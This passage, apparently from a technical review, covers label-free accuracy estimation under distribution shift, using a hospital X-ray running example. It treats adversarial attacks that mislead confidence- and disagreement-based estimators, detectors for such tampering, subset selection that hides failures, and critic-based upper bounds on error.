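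Attacks on confidence can also be harder to detect. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-100, using an attack that needs no access to the network's internals. When the attack changed the predicted class, as ordinary attacks do, the detectors were right 83%, 99% and 98% of the time. When it only raised confidence, they were right 62%, 75% and 51% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Checking a random sample of images against correct labels would still measure accuracy correctly, because it doesn't use the confidence, but it wouldn't reveal the attack, because the accuracy hasn't changed.

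Training a network on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, is a common defence against misclassification, but it doesn't make the network's confidence trustworthy under attack. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that adversarial training improved calibration on unaltered images, but that calibration error on attacked images rose rapidly as training went on. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that standard adversarial training gave little protection against their attack.

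### Why a second model may make the same mistake

The disagreement estimate doesn't use confidence, so it may look like a way around these problems. In the mixed batch above, suppose two models disagree on 5% of the unaltered images. Let s be the share of altered images on which the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first. The estimate is then

1 − [0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × (1 − s)] = 85.5% + 10% × s

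The accuracy estimate is exact if the second model never shares the error (s = 0) and 10 points too high if it always does (s = 1).

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, a property called transfer. Galloway and colleagues describe transfer between independently trained networks with different architectures. They argue that large networks trained on the same data with the same procedure overfit in the same way, so they share weaknesses. Other researchers had taken transfer as evidence against overfitting, because they thought overfitting was random and would differ between models.

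In the linear example, an alteration aimed at one model can also fool a second model that is only partly similar. If the second model's weights have the same size as the first's and matching signs on 75% of the pixels, the alteration moves its score half as far, because a quarter of the pixel changes raise the score and cancel another quarter that lower it. If both models start at +2, the first fails once each pixel changes by more than 0.004, and the second once each changes by more than 0.008. Between these values the models disagree, which reveals the problem, but beyond 0.008 they agree again and are both wrong.

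The disagreement estimate followed this pattern in the stress test. Its predicted error rose to 24.6% at a budget of 0.75 and then fell below the 5.2% it had predicted for unaltered images. The most likely reason is that the two networks increasingly made the same mistakes, although Yu and colleagues did not examine this.

Experiments on transferred attacks suggest choosing a second model that differs from the first as much as possible. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to lower a vision transformer's confidence, then gave the same images to a ResNet, which has a very different design. The ResNet's mean confidence fell from 91.6% to between 73% and 78%, compared with 46.5% when they attacked it directly. Averaging the two networks' outputs did not fully protect them either.

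Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an ensemble of five ResNets without access to it, by designing the alterations on other networks. They measured the error rate among the predictions a user would keep, averaged over all confidence cut-offs. This average rose from 6.4% to 38.1% when the other networks were also ResNets, and to 29.1% when they had different architectures. These experiments concern confidence, so they don't give the value of s for attacks that cause errors, but they suggest that a different architecture reduces transfer without preventing it.

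### Checking whether predictions survive small changes

Another approach is to make a harmless change to an image, such as blurring it slightly, and see whether the prediction stays the same. An adversarial alteration depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which blurring may disrupt.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied a score based on this idea. They apply six mild changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees, blurring it a little or brightening it slightly. The consistency score is the average of the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and one minus the mean change in confidence. For example, if four of the six changes keep the class and the confidence moves by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.67 + 0.9)/2, or 0.78.

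They tested the score on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unaltered image scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Attack budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Score | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
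| Stability of internal features | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Confidence did worse than chance at every budget. At the largest budget, the classifier was more confident on an attacked image than on an unaltered one about 98% of the time. Treating very high confidence as suspicious would exploit this pattern, but it would also flag the classifier's best predictions and would work poorly at a budget of 2. An attacker could also evade the rule by stopping at an ordinary level of confidence.

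Consistency separated the images much better. A related score, which measures how far the network's internal features move under the same six changes, did better still. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat confidence, and it did in all 42 runs.

On unaltered images, however, consistency was slightly worse than confidence at identifying errors. A proof in the same paper helps to explain why. The margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores. A small change to the image can switch the predicted class only if

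margin ≤ √2 × size of the resulting change in the raw scores

The confidence already reflects the margin, so consistency adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same raw scores respond differently to the changes. Kalita and Singh found that among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the response identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. Attacked images are different because the attacker has chosen their raw scores to mislead.

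B should therefore use consistency as a separate alarm and keep confidence in its accuracy estimator. Under ordinary corruptions, ATC's average error was 4.9 points with confidence and 12.4 points when Kalita and Singh replaced confidence with consistency. Their study adds newer evidence about confidence under attack, but it does not repeat the 2022 stress test because they did not test these estimators on attacked images.

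The alarm is also less reliable against an attacker who knows about it. For four of the networks, Kalita and Singh designed an attack that tries both to cause an error and to keep the prediction stable. When the attack gave stability a large weight, consistency failed completely, with an AUROC of 0.05 at a budget of 8, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction. They conclude that this attack can rarely fool the model while keeping the prediction stable.

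Attacks that put a smaller weight on stability are more worrying for B. At the same budget, 86% of them changed the prediction and the AUROC was 0.67, compared with 100% and 0.76 for the attack that ignored the alarm. An attacker could therefore still change most predictions while making detection harder. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the method is robust against them.

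### Testing a whole batch for tampering

Detecting a single adversarial example is known to be difficult, but Yu and colleagues suggest that detection may be easier in accuracy estimation, because the user sees a whole batch of inputs. They did not test this.

A score that makes many mistakes on single images can still reveal tampering in a large batch. Suppose a score such as consistency averages one standard deviation lower on altered images. Its AUROC on single images is only about 0.76. If 10% of a batch is altered, the batch's mean score falls by 0.1 standard deviations. With 1,000 images, that is about three times the standard error of the mean and fairly easy to notice. With 100 images, it is only one standard error, which could easily be chance.

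The experimental evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution by comparing the similarity of items within each set with the similarity between sets. One set contained only natural images, and the other was either entirely natural or entirely adversarial. Detecting an entirely adversarial set should be much easier than finding a few altered images in a batch, but the test still missed attacks on CIFAR photographs with sets of 10,000 images.

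Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, attribute such failures to how earlier researchers had used the test. They replaced its simple measure of similarity with one based on a deep network, tuned the test for maximum sensitivity, and corrected for possible dependence among adversarial examples. With these changes the test detected adversarial data, so the 2017 result doesn't rule out batch tests. But if a simple version of the test finds nothing, the data may still have been tampered with.

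Neither result shows that a test would detect a batch in which only 10% of the images are altered. The distance that MMD measures would be a tenth of what it is for a fully altered batch, so B would need roughly 100 times as many images for the same chance of detection. An attacker who knows which test B uses may also be able to make the altered images look more typical.

If B compares its images with A's, the test may react to differences in scanners and patients. B should instead compare them with images of its own that it knows are unaltered, such as copies taken directly from the scanner. If B has a trusted copy of every image, it doesn't need a statistical test, because comparing a checksum computed at the scanner with one computed before classification will reveal a change to even one pixel.

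B can't tell from a positive test result how many predictions are wrong, so it should stop using the accuracy estimate until it has labelled some of the images. A matching checksum rules out changes made after the scan, but someone could still have chosen unaltered images to mislead the estimator.

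## When the data are selected so that models agree

Suppose a company offers hospital B a pneumonia classifier, along with 200 genuine X-rays to test it on. B runs the classifier and a second model on these images, finds that the two always agree, and estimates the accuracy at 100%. The estimate is wrong if the company picked images on which both models make the same mistakes. Any rule that decides which inputs reach the classifier can remove the disagreement that the estimator depends on, even if nobody intends to mislead.

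### Why disagreement matches error only on average

Jiang and colleagues report that many images have more disagreement between models than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the differences cancel over the whole dataset. In a batch made up mainly of images with more error than disagreement, the differences don't cancel, and the estimated accuracy is too high. An early explanation of why disagreement between two models tracks their error assumed instead that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, which would make disagreement equal error on each image.

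The balance depends on the condition in Jiang and colleagues' theorem, that the ensemble of networks from different random seeds is calibrated. Of the inputs that a share q of the networks assign to class k, a share q must belong to that class. If h̃ₖ(x) is the share of networks that assign input x to class k, the condition is

p(Y = k | h̃ₖ(X) = q) = q

Expected disagreement also equals expected error under a weaker condition, which averages over the classes. If the ensemble is only roughly calibrated, the gap between the two is at most its calibration error.

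In one experiment, ResNets trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of test images on average and disagreed on 30.7%. The calibration error was about 0.10, so under the theorem these two rates could differ by up to about 10 points, and they differed by 3. Networks trained on separate halves of the data shared fewer mistakes, with an average error of 34.1% and disagreement of 35.4%.

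Jiang and colleagues also tried PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most changes of style, but not from photographs to sketches, sketches to photographs, or photographs to cartoons.

Kirsch and Gal call the argument circular, because the labels B would need to check the calibration would also let it measure accuracy directly. Checking calibration is harder than measuring accuracy, because B would need enough labelled X-rays at each level of agreement, not just enough overall. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the published version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

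One could instead assume that an ensemble calibrated on the source stays calibrated. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were less well calibrated on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10's own test set; CINIC-10 adds shrunken photographs from ImageNet. However, the error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can therefore be a useful signal even where the theorem doesn't explain it, but B then has no guarantee that the same relation holds for its own X-rays.

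### Selecting the errors that two models share

The table shows how selection makes an exactly correct estimate wrong. It groups 1,000 invented X-rays by whether each of two models classifies them correctly, and shows three selections from them.

| | All X-rays | Models agree | 200 chosen | 50 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 850 | 150 | 0 |
| Only the first right | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
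| Only the second right | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First model's true error | 10% | 5.6% | 25% | 100% |
| Estimated error | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With two classes, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The first model gets 100 X-rays wrong, and the second gets 50 of those wrong too. The models also disagree on 100 X-rays, because disagreement excludes the 50 shared errors but includes 50 X-rays that only the second model gets wrong. In a calibrated ensemble, the number of shared errors and the number of errors made only by the second model are equal in expectation. If the selected data exclude every X-ray on which the models disagree, the estimated error is zero, whatever share of the remaining X-rays both models get wrong.

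The selection in the second column requires only the two models' predictions, while the last two also require the correct labels. With more than two classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree, so a selector would have to look for images on which they choose the same wrong class.

The images of planes over the sea that several copies of a network mistook for ships are of this kind. Şimşek and colleagues found that combining networks helps when a misleading feature is weakly correlated with several classes. A feature tied to a single wrong class tends to lead all the networks to make the same mistake, so images with that feature are likely to remain when the data are selected for agreement.

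### When the agreement line gives a warning

With agreement-on-the-line, B can at least check whether the agreements fall on a straight line, which Baek and colleagues call a "sanity check". This check would have given a warning on the tissue images of Camelyon17, where agreement and accuracy both followed a line poorly. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the linear pattern is universal.

A harder case for the check would be a target on which accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that standard benchmarks contain large subsets where this happens.

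### How OODSelect finds the subsets

Their method, OODSelect, changes no images and works as follows:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the source data, depending on the dataset, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source data.
2. Run every model on the labelled target data and record which predictions are right.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each target input a weight between 0 and 1.
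4. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise

   correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

Here "correlation" is the correlation across models between source accuracy and accuracy on the weighted inputs, after a probit transform of both. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ controls how strictly it does so.
5. Measure the correlation on the resulting subset with models that were not used to select it.

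OODSelect tends to take weight away from inputs that mainly the better source models get right, because they raise the correlation, and to keep inputs that mainly the worse models get right, because they lower it. Step 2 needs labels, so hospital B can't use OODSelect to look for such a subset among its unlabelled X-rays.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that met this standard in each dataset. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, which limits the influence of a few unusual models.

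| Target data | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, full target | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
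| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wild animals at a new camera site (Terra Incognita) | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have a reversed subset that makes up more than half of the target data. The paper gives two correlations for that subset, one of them −0.60, and both are negative. Smaller subsets can show much stronger reversals, such as a correlation of −0.99 for 30,000 chest X-rays.

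Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their results aren't due to unusual models. This is convincing for the chest X-rays and the comments. But the rank correlation is positive on the sketches and at Camelyon17's hospital 5, so the reversals in these two datasets may come from a small number of models.

A negative correlation shows that accuracy on a subset falls fairly consistently as source accuracy rises, but not how much it falls. Suppose a model with lower source accuracy gets 75% on a subset with 77% of the X-rays and 50% on the rest, while a model with higher source accuracy gets 72% and 80%. Overall accuracy then rises from 69% to 74%, which hides a drop of only three points on the subset. The subset can also include many X-rays that every model gets right, since these barely affect how the models compare, so 77% is not the share of X-rays on which better models do worse.

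Correlations stayed strongly positive in random subsets. In small subsets of the images that models misclassified most often, correlations were usually near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals. Wrong labels might explain part of them. If a clear X-ray is labeled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it clear and be marked wrong, while weaker models are sometimes marked right. Testing the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out.

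Choosing the images least like the source doesn't find the reversed subsets either. Salaudeen and colleagues tried this, measuring distance with CLIP's internal features, and often found positive correlations. A check on the size of the shift could therefore miss a subset on which the better source models do worse.

### What agreement would look like on a reversed subset

Salaudeen and colleagues did not test the disagreement estimate, agreement-on-the-line or any other label-free estimator on these subsets, so we can only infer whether agreement would give a warning there.

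In a two-class task, agreement cannot distinguish an accuracy from its mirror image. If someone reversed every label, a model with 80% accuracy would have 20%, while all the agreements between models stayed the same. For two models with accuracy a that err independently of each other, agreement is

a² + (1 − a)²

which is 68% both when a is 80% and when it is 20%. The next table applies this to four invented pairs of models. Both models in a pair have the same accuracy, and their errors are independent on the source and on the selected subset. The last column is the accuracy that ALine-S, the simpler agreement-on-the-line estimator, gives for the subset.

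| Source accuracy | Subset accuracy | Source agreement | Subset agreement | ALine-S estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 68% | 52% | 66% |
| 85% | 30% | 74.5% | 58% | 73% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 68% | 81% |
| 95% | 10% | 90.5% | 82% | 89% |

After the probit transform, a straight line explains more than 99% of the variance in subset agreement. B would see an almost perfect line and trust it, but that line slopes upwards, whereas the line for accuracy slopes downwards. For the last pair, the accuracy estimate is 79 points too high.

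This example works only with accuracies below 50%. If accuracy fell only from 80% to 60% as source accuracy rose, agreement between models with independent errors would fall from 68% to 52%. The agreement line would slope downwards, so B would know that something was wrong. Shared errors could still hide the problem, because two models that make identical mistakes agree on everything, even if each is only 60% accurate.

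The published results don't show which case is typical. Some models were near or below chance on the Terra Incognita subset, while all were above chance on Camelyon17. For the two-class datasets, researchers could find out from the records OODSelect already uses of which examples each model got right, since two models agree when both are right or both are wrong.

The reversals also depend on the models tested. When Salaudeen and colleagues used some network families to select a chest X-ray subset and tested other families on it, the reversal was weaker but still present. Vision-language models used without further training showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen these public datasets in training, or the source and the subset may both have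 been new to them.

### Are selected subsets artificial?

Salaudeen and colleagues answer the possible objection that a search through thousands of images will always find some odd combination that no hospital would ever receive by pointing out that their subsets have recognisable content. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out resemble the training data, for example bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight. A camera that mostly works at night could easily produce a batch like the selected one.

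For the chest X-rays, they used patient records to compare the selected images with the full target set. The subset differed significantly in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining around the lungs). Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the region around the heart). A ward that specialises in such patients would receive a similar selection of patients without anyone intending it.

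The size of these differences is harder to judge. The paper reports that the pleural category makes up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full target, but also that 39% of the subset has no abnormal finding. The 68% and 39% add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the X-rays in the subset. With tens of thousands of images, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

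Most of the other datasets have no such records. Salaudeen and colleagues ran the selection separately for each subset size and found that the results overlapped more than random selections would. This shows that the method tends to select the same images, but not that those images have a common meaning. They also used AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but this did not work consistently. For example, one description for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic".

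The evidence that this kind of selection happens naturally is therefore good for the chest X-rays, suggestive for the wildlife images and weak elsewhere. The objection matters little when someone is trying to mislead B, because that person can pick any genuine images that serve the purpose.

### Who selects the data in practice

An altered image may fool one model and not another, but an opponent who selects genuine images can look up which ones both models get wrong and use only those. The opponent can also favour errors that both models make with high confidence, which raises AC and ATC along with the disagreement estimate. Statistical tests for altered pixels don't detect this selection, because the images are genuine. B's best protection is to draw the batch itself, at random, from all the X-rays it receives.

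A more ordinary cause is a filter in the hospital's own data pipeline. Suppose B sends every X-ray on which its two models disagree to a radiologist and lets the classifier decide the rest. This is sensible, and in the table of 1,000 X-rays it lowers the classifier's error from 10% to 5.6%. But if B then applies the disagreement estimate to the remaining 900, the estimated accuracy is 100%, because the models agree on all of them. A confidence filter can have the same effect on ATC. If the classifier handles only X-rays with a confidence above 0.8 and the ATC threshold is 0.75, every X-ray exceeds the threshold and ATC also estimates 100% accuracy.

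B can avoid this by comparing the classifier with a third model that wasn't used in the filter. If the ensemble is calibrated on the original 1,000 X-rays and the third model comes from the same ensemble, the third model should differ from the classifier on about 50 of the remaining 900, which matches the classifier's 50 errors. This doesn't work if someone uses the labels to select the data. If B received only the 50 X-rays that the first two models both got wrong, the third model would be expected to differ from the classifier on at most half of them, so the estimated accuracy would be at least 50% when the true accuracy was zero.

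Researchers also select data when they choose benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy-on-the-line disappears. A benchmark fails to meet them if its shift does not change a spurious correlation in a way that lowers accuracy on the target.

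A weaker correlation isn't always harmful. Suppose one model uses only the lungs and is 85% accurate at both hospitals, while another uses only the printed mark and is 95% accurate at hospital A. If the mark still matches the label in 90% of cases at hospital B, the second model is still more accurate, and its reliance on the mark goes unnoticed. It becomes less accurate than the first only if the match rate at B falls below 85%.

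Their audit found that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy-on-the-line, so they are poor tests of this kind of reliance. They list a few suitable datasets and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features go together. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

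The audit weakens the evidence for agreement-on-the-line, because a good record on benchmarks where source accuracy predicts target accuracy is little evidence of how the method will perform on targets where that relationship fails. Users whose data resemble the whole benchmark can fairly argue that a correlation that still helps on average isn't spurious. That argument doesn't hold for a hospital ward whose patients resemble a subset on which the correlation does harm.

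Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on every new benchmark and evaluating models on the large subsets it finds. They published their subsets, so researchers can test an estimator on them without repeating the search. A group of hospitals with shared labels could also run its own search, but it would need many models. For Camelyon17, the correlation between source and target accuracy became stable only after about 610 models.

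### Shared errors among large language models

The disagreement estimate works better when the second model makes different mistakes, and recent evidence suggests that such a model may be getting harder to find among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, so models do not count as similar just because both answer easy questions correctly. Errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture.

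To see what this means for an accuracy estimate, suppose two models each get 70% of questions right and are both wrong on 20%. Each is then also wrong on 10% that the other gets right. If g is the share of joint errors on which they give the same answer, their disagreement is

10% + 10% + 20% × (1 − g) = 40% − 20% × g

The true error is 30%, so the estimate is exact when g is 50%. With four options and wrong answers chosen at random, g would be 33%, and the estimated error would be 33%, which is slightly too high. If g were 80%, the estimated error would be 24%, and the accuracy estimate would be 6 points too high.

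g can be high even if the models didn't learn the same shortcut. The paper notes that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, so accurate models may prefer them. Either cause affects the disagreement estimate in the same way. A second model from another developer, with a different base architecture, should share fewer errors with the first, but two very accurate models may still have many errors in common.

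## Replacing the estimate with an upper bound on error

Hospital B can look for an error rate that its classifier is unlikely to exceed, instead of estimating the classifier's accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg derived such a bound in 2023. Like the estimators, it uses labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, so it also needs an assumption, but this one is easier to state and examine.

### Deriving the bound

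Take the classifier h and any other classifier g. Their disagreement discrepancy is how much more often they differ on the target than on the source:

Δ(h, g) = disagreement on target − disagreement on source

Now let g be the true labelling, which gives every input its correct class. Every disagreement with it is an error, so

target error = source error + Δ(h, true labelling)

This equation is exact, but B can't use it without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace the true labelling with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with h on the source and to disagree with it as much as possible on the target. They assume that the truth is no worse for h than the critic:

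Δ(h, true labelling) ≤ Δ(h, critic)

They argue that nobody chose the true labelling to make h fail, whereas the critic is trained to do that. They consider a very complicated true labelling unlikely, so the critic can be a simple classifier.

B measures the source error and the critic's discrepancy on held-out samples of n_S source and n_T target inputs. Under the assumption, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

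target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

The last term accounts for random variation in the samples. At a failure rate of 1%, it is about 7.6 points with 2,000 source and 2,000 target inputs, and about 19.6 points with 2,000 source and 68 target inputs. Source inputs matter more because each one affects both the measured error and the measured disagreement. Starting from 2,000 of each, quadrupling A's labelled images lowers the term to 4.8 points, while quadrupling B's unlabelled images lowers it only to 7.0.

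Suppose the classifier's error at A is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of A's images and 22% of B's. With 2,000 images from each hospital, the bound on its error at B is 10 + 18 + 7.6, or 35.6%, so its accuracy there should be at least 64.4%.

Rosenfeld and Garg prove only the sampling term of their bound. They point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, which is why their title has "almost" before "provable".

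### Training the critic

Training needs a smooth loss, because a count of disagreements doesn't change when the critic's weights move slightly. For agreement on the source, Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For disagreement on the target, they propose

loss = log₂(1 + exp(s_y − average of the other scores))

where y is the class that h predicts and s_y is the critic's raw score for it. The loss is at least 1 whenever the critic also predicts y, and approaches 0 as s_y falls far below the other scores. An earlier proposal rewarded the critic without limit for lowering s_y, so a critic could achieve an excellent loss by disagreeing violently on a few images and agreeing on the rest.

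The critic is a single linear layer on top of the trained network. Its input can be either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw class scores. Using logits gives the critic fewer ways to disagree with the network, which usually lowers the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

### How often the bound held

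They tested the bound, with a failure rate δ of 1%, on the 11 image benchmarks where the older estimators had overestimated accuracy on most shifts. The last two columns are for networks with domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target data look alike in the network's features.

| Version of the bound | MAE (points) | Coverage | MAE, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
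|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Logits | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
| Logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

For ordinary networks, the logit version failed in about one case in ninety, where it was only 0.1 points too optimistic. The bounds remained valid even where accuracy had fallen by 70 points. But they are loose. With the feature version, a classifier that is 90% accurate might get a guarantee of only about 62%, which could lead B to reject a good model.

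Domain-adversarial training undermines the assumption because a critic can double as a detector of target inputs. Guess "target" when the critic and h disagree, and "source" when they agree. On an equal mix of both, the guess is right with probability

(1 + Δ(h, critic)) / 2

If training has made the two so similar that no such guess is right more than 55% of the time, the discrepancy can't exceed 10 points. With a source error of 10% and a sampling term of 7.6 points, the bound is then at most 27.6%, however high the true error is. The feature version still held for all these networks, so B should use that version if it has adapted its classifier this way.

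Difficulty training the critic can be a further sign, available without labels, that the bound may be invalid. As Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to fewer combinations of features, the bound became tighter and eventually invalid, and around that point the critic became harder to train. They measure this difficulty by dividing the critic's highest agreement with h on the source data by its initial agreement plus the total size of all rises and falls up to that maximum. If agreement rises from 60% straight to 90%, the score is 1. If it goes from 60% to 80%, back to 70% and then to 90%, the score is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Low scores tended to go with invalid bounds, but the relation was loose, and they say it was the first score they tried.

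### Adding a margin to the older estimators

B could also keep a simpler estimator and subtract a safety margin fitted on other benchmarks. Rosenfeld and Garg's test of this remedy gave these results for ordinary networks:

| Method | Coverage aimed for | Coverage reached | MAE (points) | Mean overestimation where too high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC with margin | 95% | 92.2% | 20.1 | 13.8 |
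| ATC with margin | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| COT with margin | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| ATC with margin | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 | 12.7 |
| COT with margin | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| Critic bound, logits | 99% | 98.9% | 15.0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the estimates by a fitted factor, instead of subtracting a margin, gave broadly similar results. In the paper's figures at 95%, COT is slightly closer to the true accuracy than the bound and ATC is equally close, although according to the main text such adjustments leave the older methods with a higher MAE than the bound. The bound's advantage is that its remaining failures are far smaller. Its sampling term also shrinks as data accumulate, unlike a margin.

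### Two follow-ups from 2025

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tried to make the bound less pessimistic. Some target inputs closely resemble source inputs, and the critic has to both agree and disagree on these. They train another classifier to tell source from target, and give target inputs less weight in the disagreement loss the more they look like source inputs. The method also assumes that h does no worse on the target than on the source where the two overlap.

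They reran the original logit bound on nearly the same benchmarks, adding the toxic-comment task CivilComments, and again measured 99% coverage, with an MAE of 15.3 points. Their version reduced the MAE to 11.9 points, but coverage fell to 93%. They regard this loss as modest, but the theorem allows a 1% failure rate and the new bound failed on almost 7% of cases, so B should treat the new bound as a cautious estimate, not a 99% guarantee.

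Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in the disagreement loss. To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with h wherever inputs are more common in the target than in the source. With K classes, a critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only where they are more common by a factor of at least

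(2K − 2)/K

For ten classes the factor is 1.8. Suppose one kind of image makes up 30% of the source and 50% of the target. Disagreeing with h on all of these images would add 20 points to the discrepancy, but the ratio of target to source is only 1.67, which is below 1.8, so the critic agrees with h and the bound comes out 20 points too low. More data doesn't correct this. Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the critic's probability for the class that h predicts, and prove that minimising it maximises the discrepancy if the critic can be any function. With two classes the factor is 1 and the two losses are equivalent, so the flaw doesn't affect B's choice between "pneumonia" and "clear".

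In their replication on 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. For domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. With either loss, the bounds exceeded the permitted failure rate when that rate was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but their check excluded domain-adversarial networks.

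Marchant and colleagues also tested an alarm for target samples too small for a useful bound, though an alarm doesn't limit the error rate. Detectron, an existing method, flags a shift as harmful if a critic disagrees with the model unusually often on the target. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, the new loss raised Detectron's AUROC for detecting the shift from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten patients, which is far too few for the bound, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with twenty.

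These experiments mostly use ResNets and DenseNets, so the coverage figures may not carry over to today's large pretrained models. The main exception is Mishra and Liu's comment task, which uses the language model BERT.

### When the truth can be worse than the critic

The assumption can fail if the critic's inputs don't include what has changed. In the linear simulation behind Projection Norm, the model gives no weight to the features that vary only in the target. A critic that takes these features as input can agree with the model on every source input and disagree on up to half of the target, so the bound holds. If the critic's only input is the model's outputs, its discrepancy is zero, because those outputs have the same distribution in the source and the target, but the true error can be 25% or 40%.

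The same happens with spurious features. In the earlier example of the printed mark, the classifier's accuracy at B is 10% when the mark's link to pneumonia reverses and the signs in the lungs are fainter. A linear critic given both features can learn to predict from the lung signs alone, which matches the true labels, so the bound on error is at least 90%. If the critic is given only the classifier's score and the two classes are equally common, it can do no better than raise or lower the score required to predict pneumonia. It then disagrees with the classifier on 45% of B's images and 1.5% of A's, and the bound on error is 45% before the sampling term, half the true error rate.

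Using features doesn't always solve this. If a network has learned only the spurious feature, its internal features contain too little information for a critic to recover the true labelling. This was nearly the case for the network that learned digits and ignored photographs. Real networks usually keep more information, which probably explains the high coverage on benchmarks.

New groups are less of a problem for the overall bound. If children make up 10% of B's patients, a critic that disagrees on every child and no adult adds 10 points to the bound, enough to cover any error rate among the children. But the overall bound doesn't limit the error among children, and a separate bound for a ward with 68 X-rays would include a sampling term of almost 20 points.

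The derivation also requires both hospitals to label images the same way. Suppose B's X-rays look exactly like A's, but B's doctors define pneumonia differently and give 15% of the images a different label than A's doctors would. No critic can disagree more on B's images than on A's, so the bound is 10% + 7.6% = 17.6%, while the true error could be 25%. Mishra and Liu show that the general bound needs an extra term λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that one classifier in the critic's class can achieve. In this example λ is at least 15%. Calculating λ would require labels from B, so Mishra and Liu also set it to zero in practice.

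A theoretical paper, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), gives a guarantee that holds for every labelling of the target. It requires that, for every candidate classifier f,

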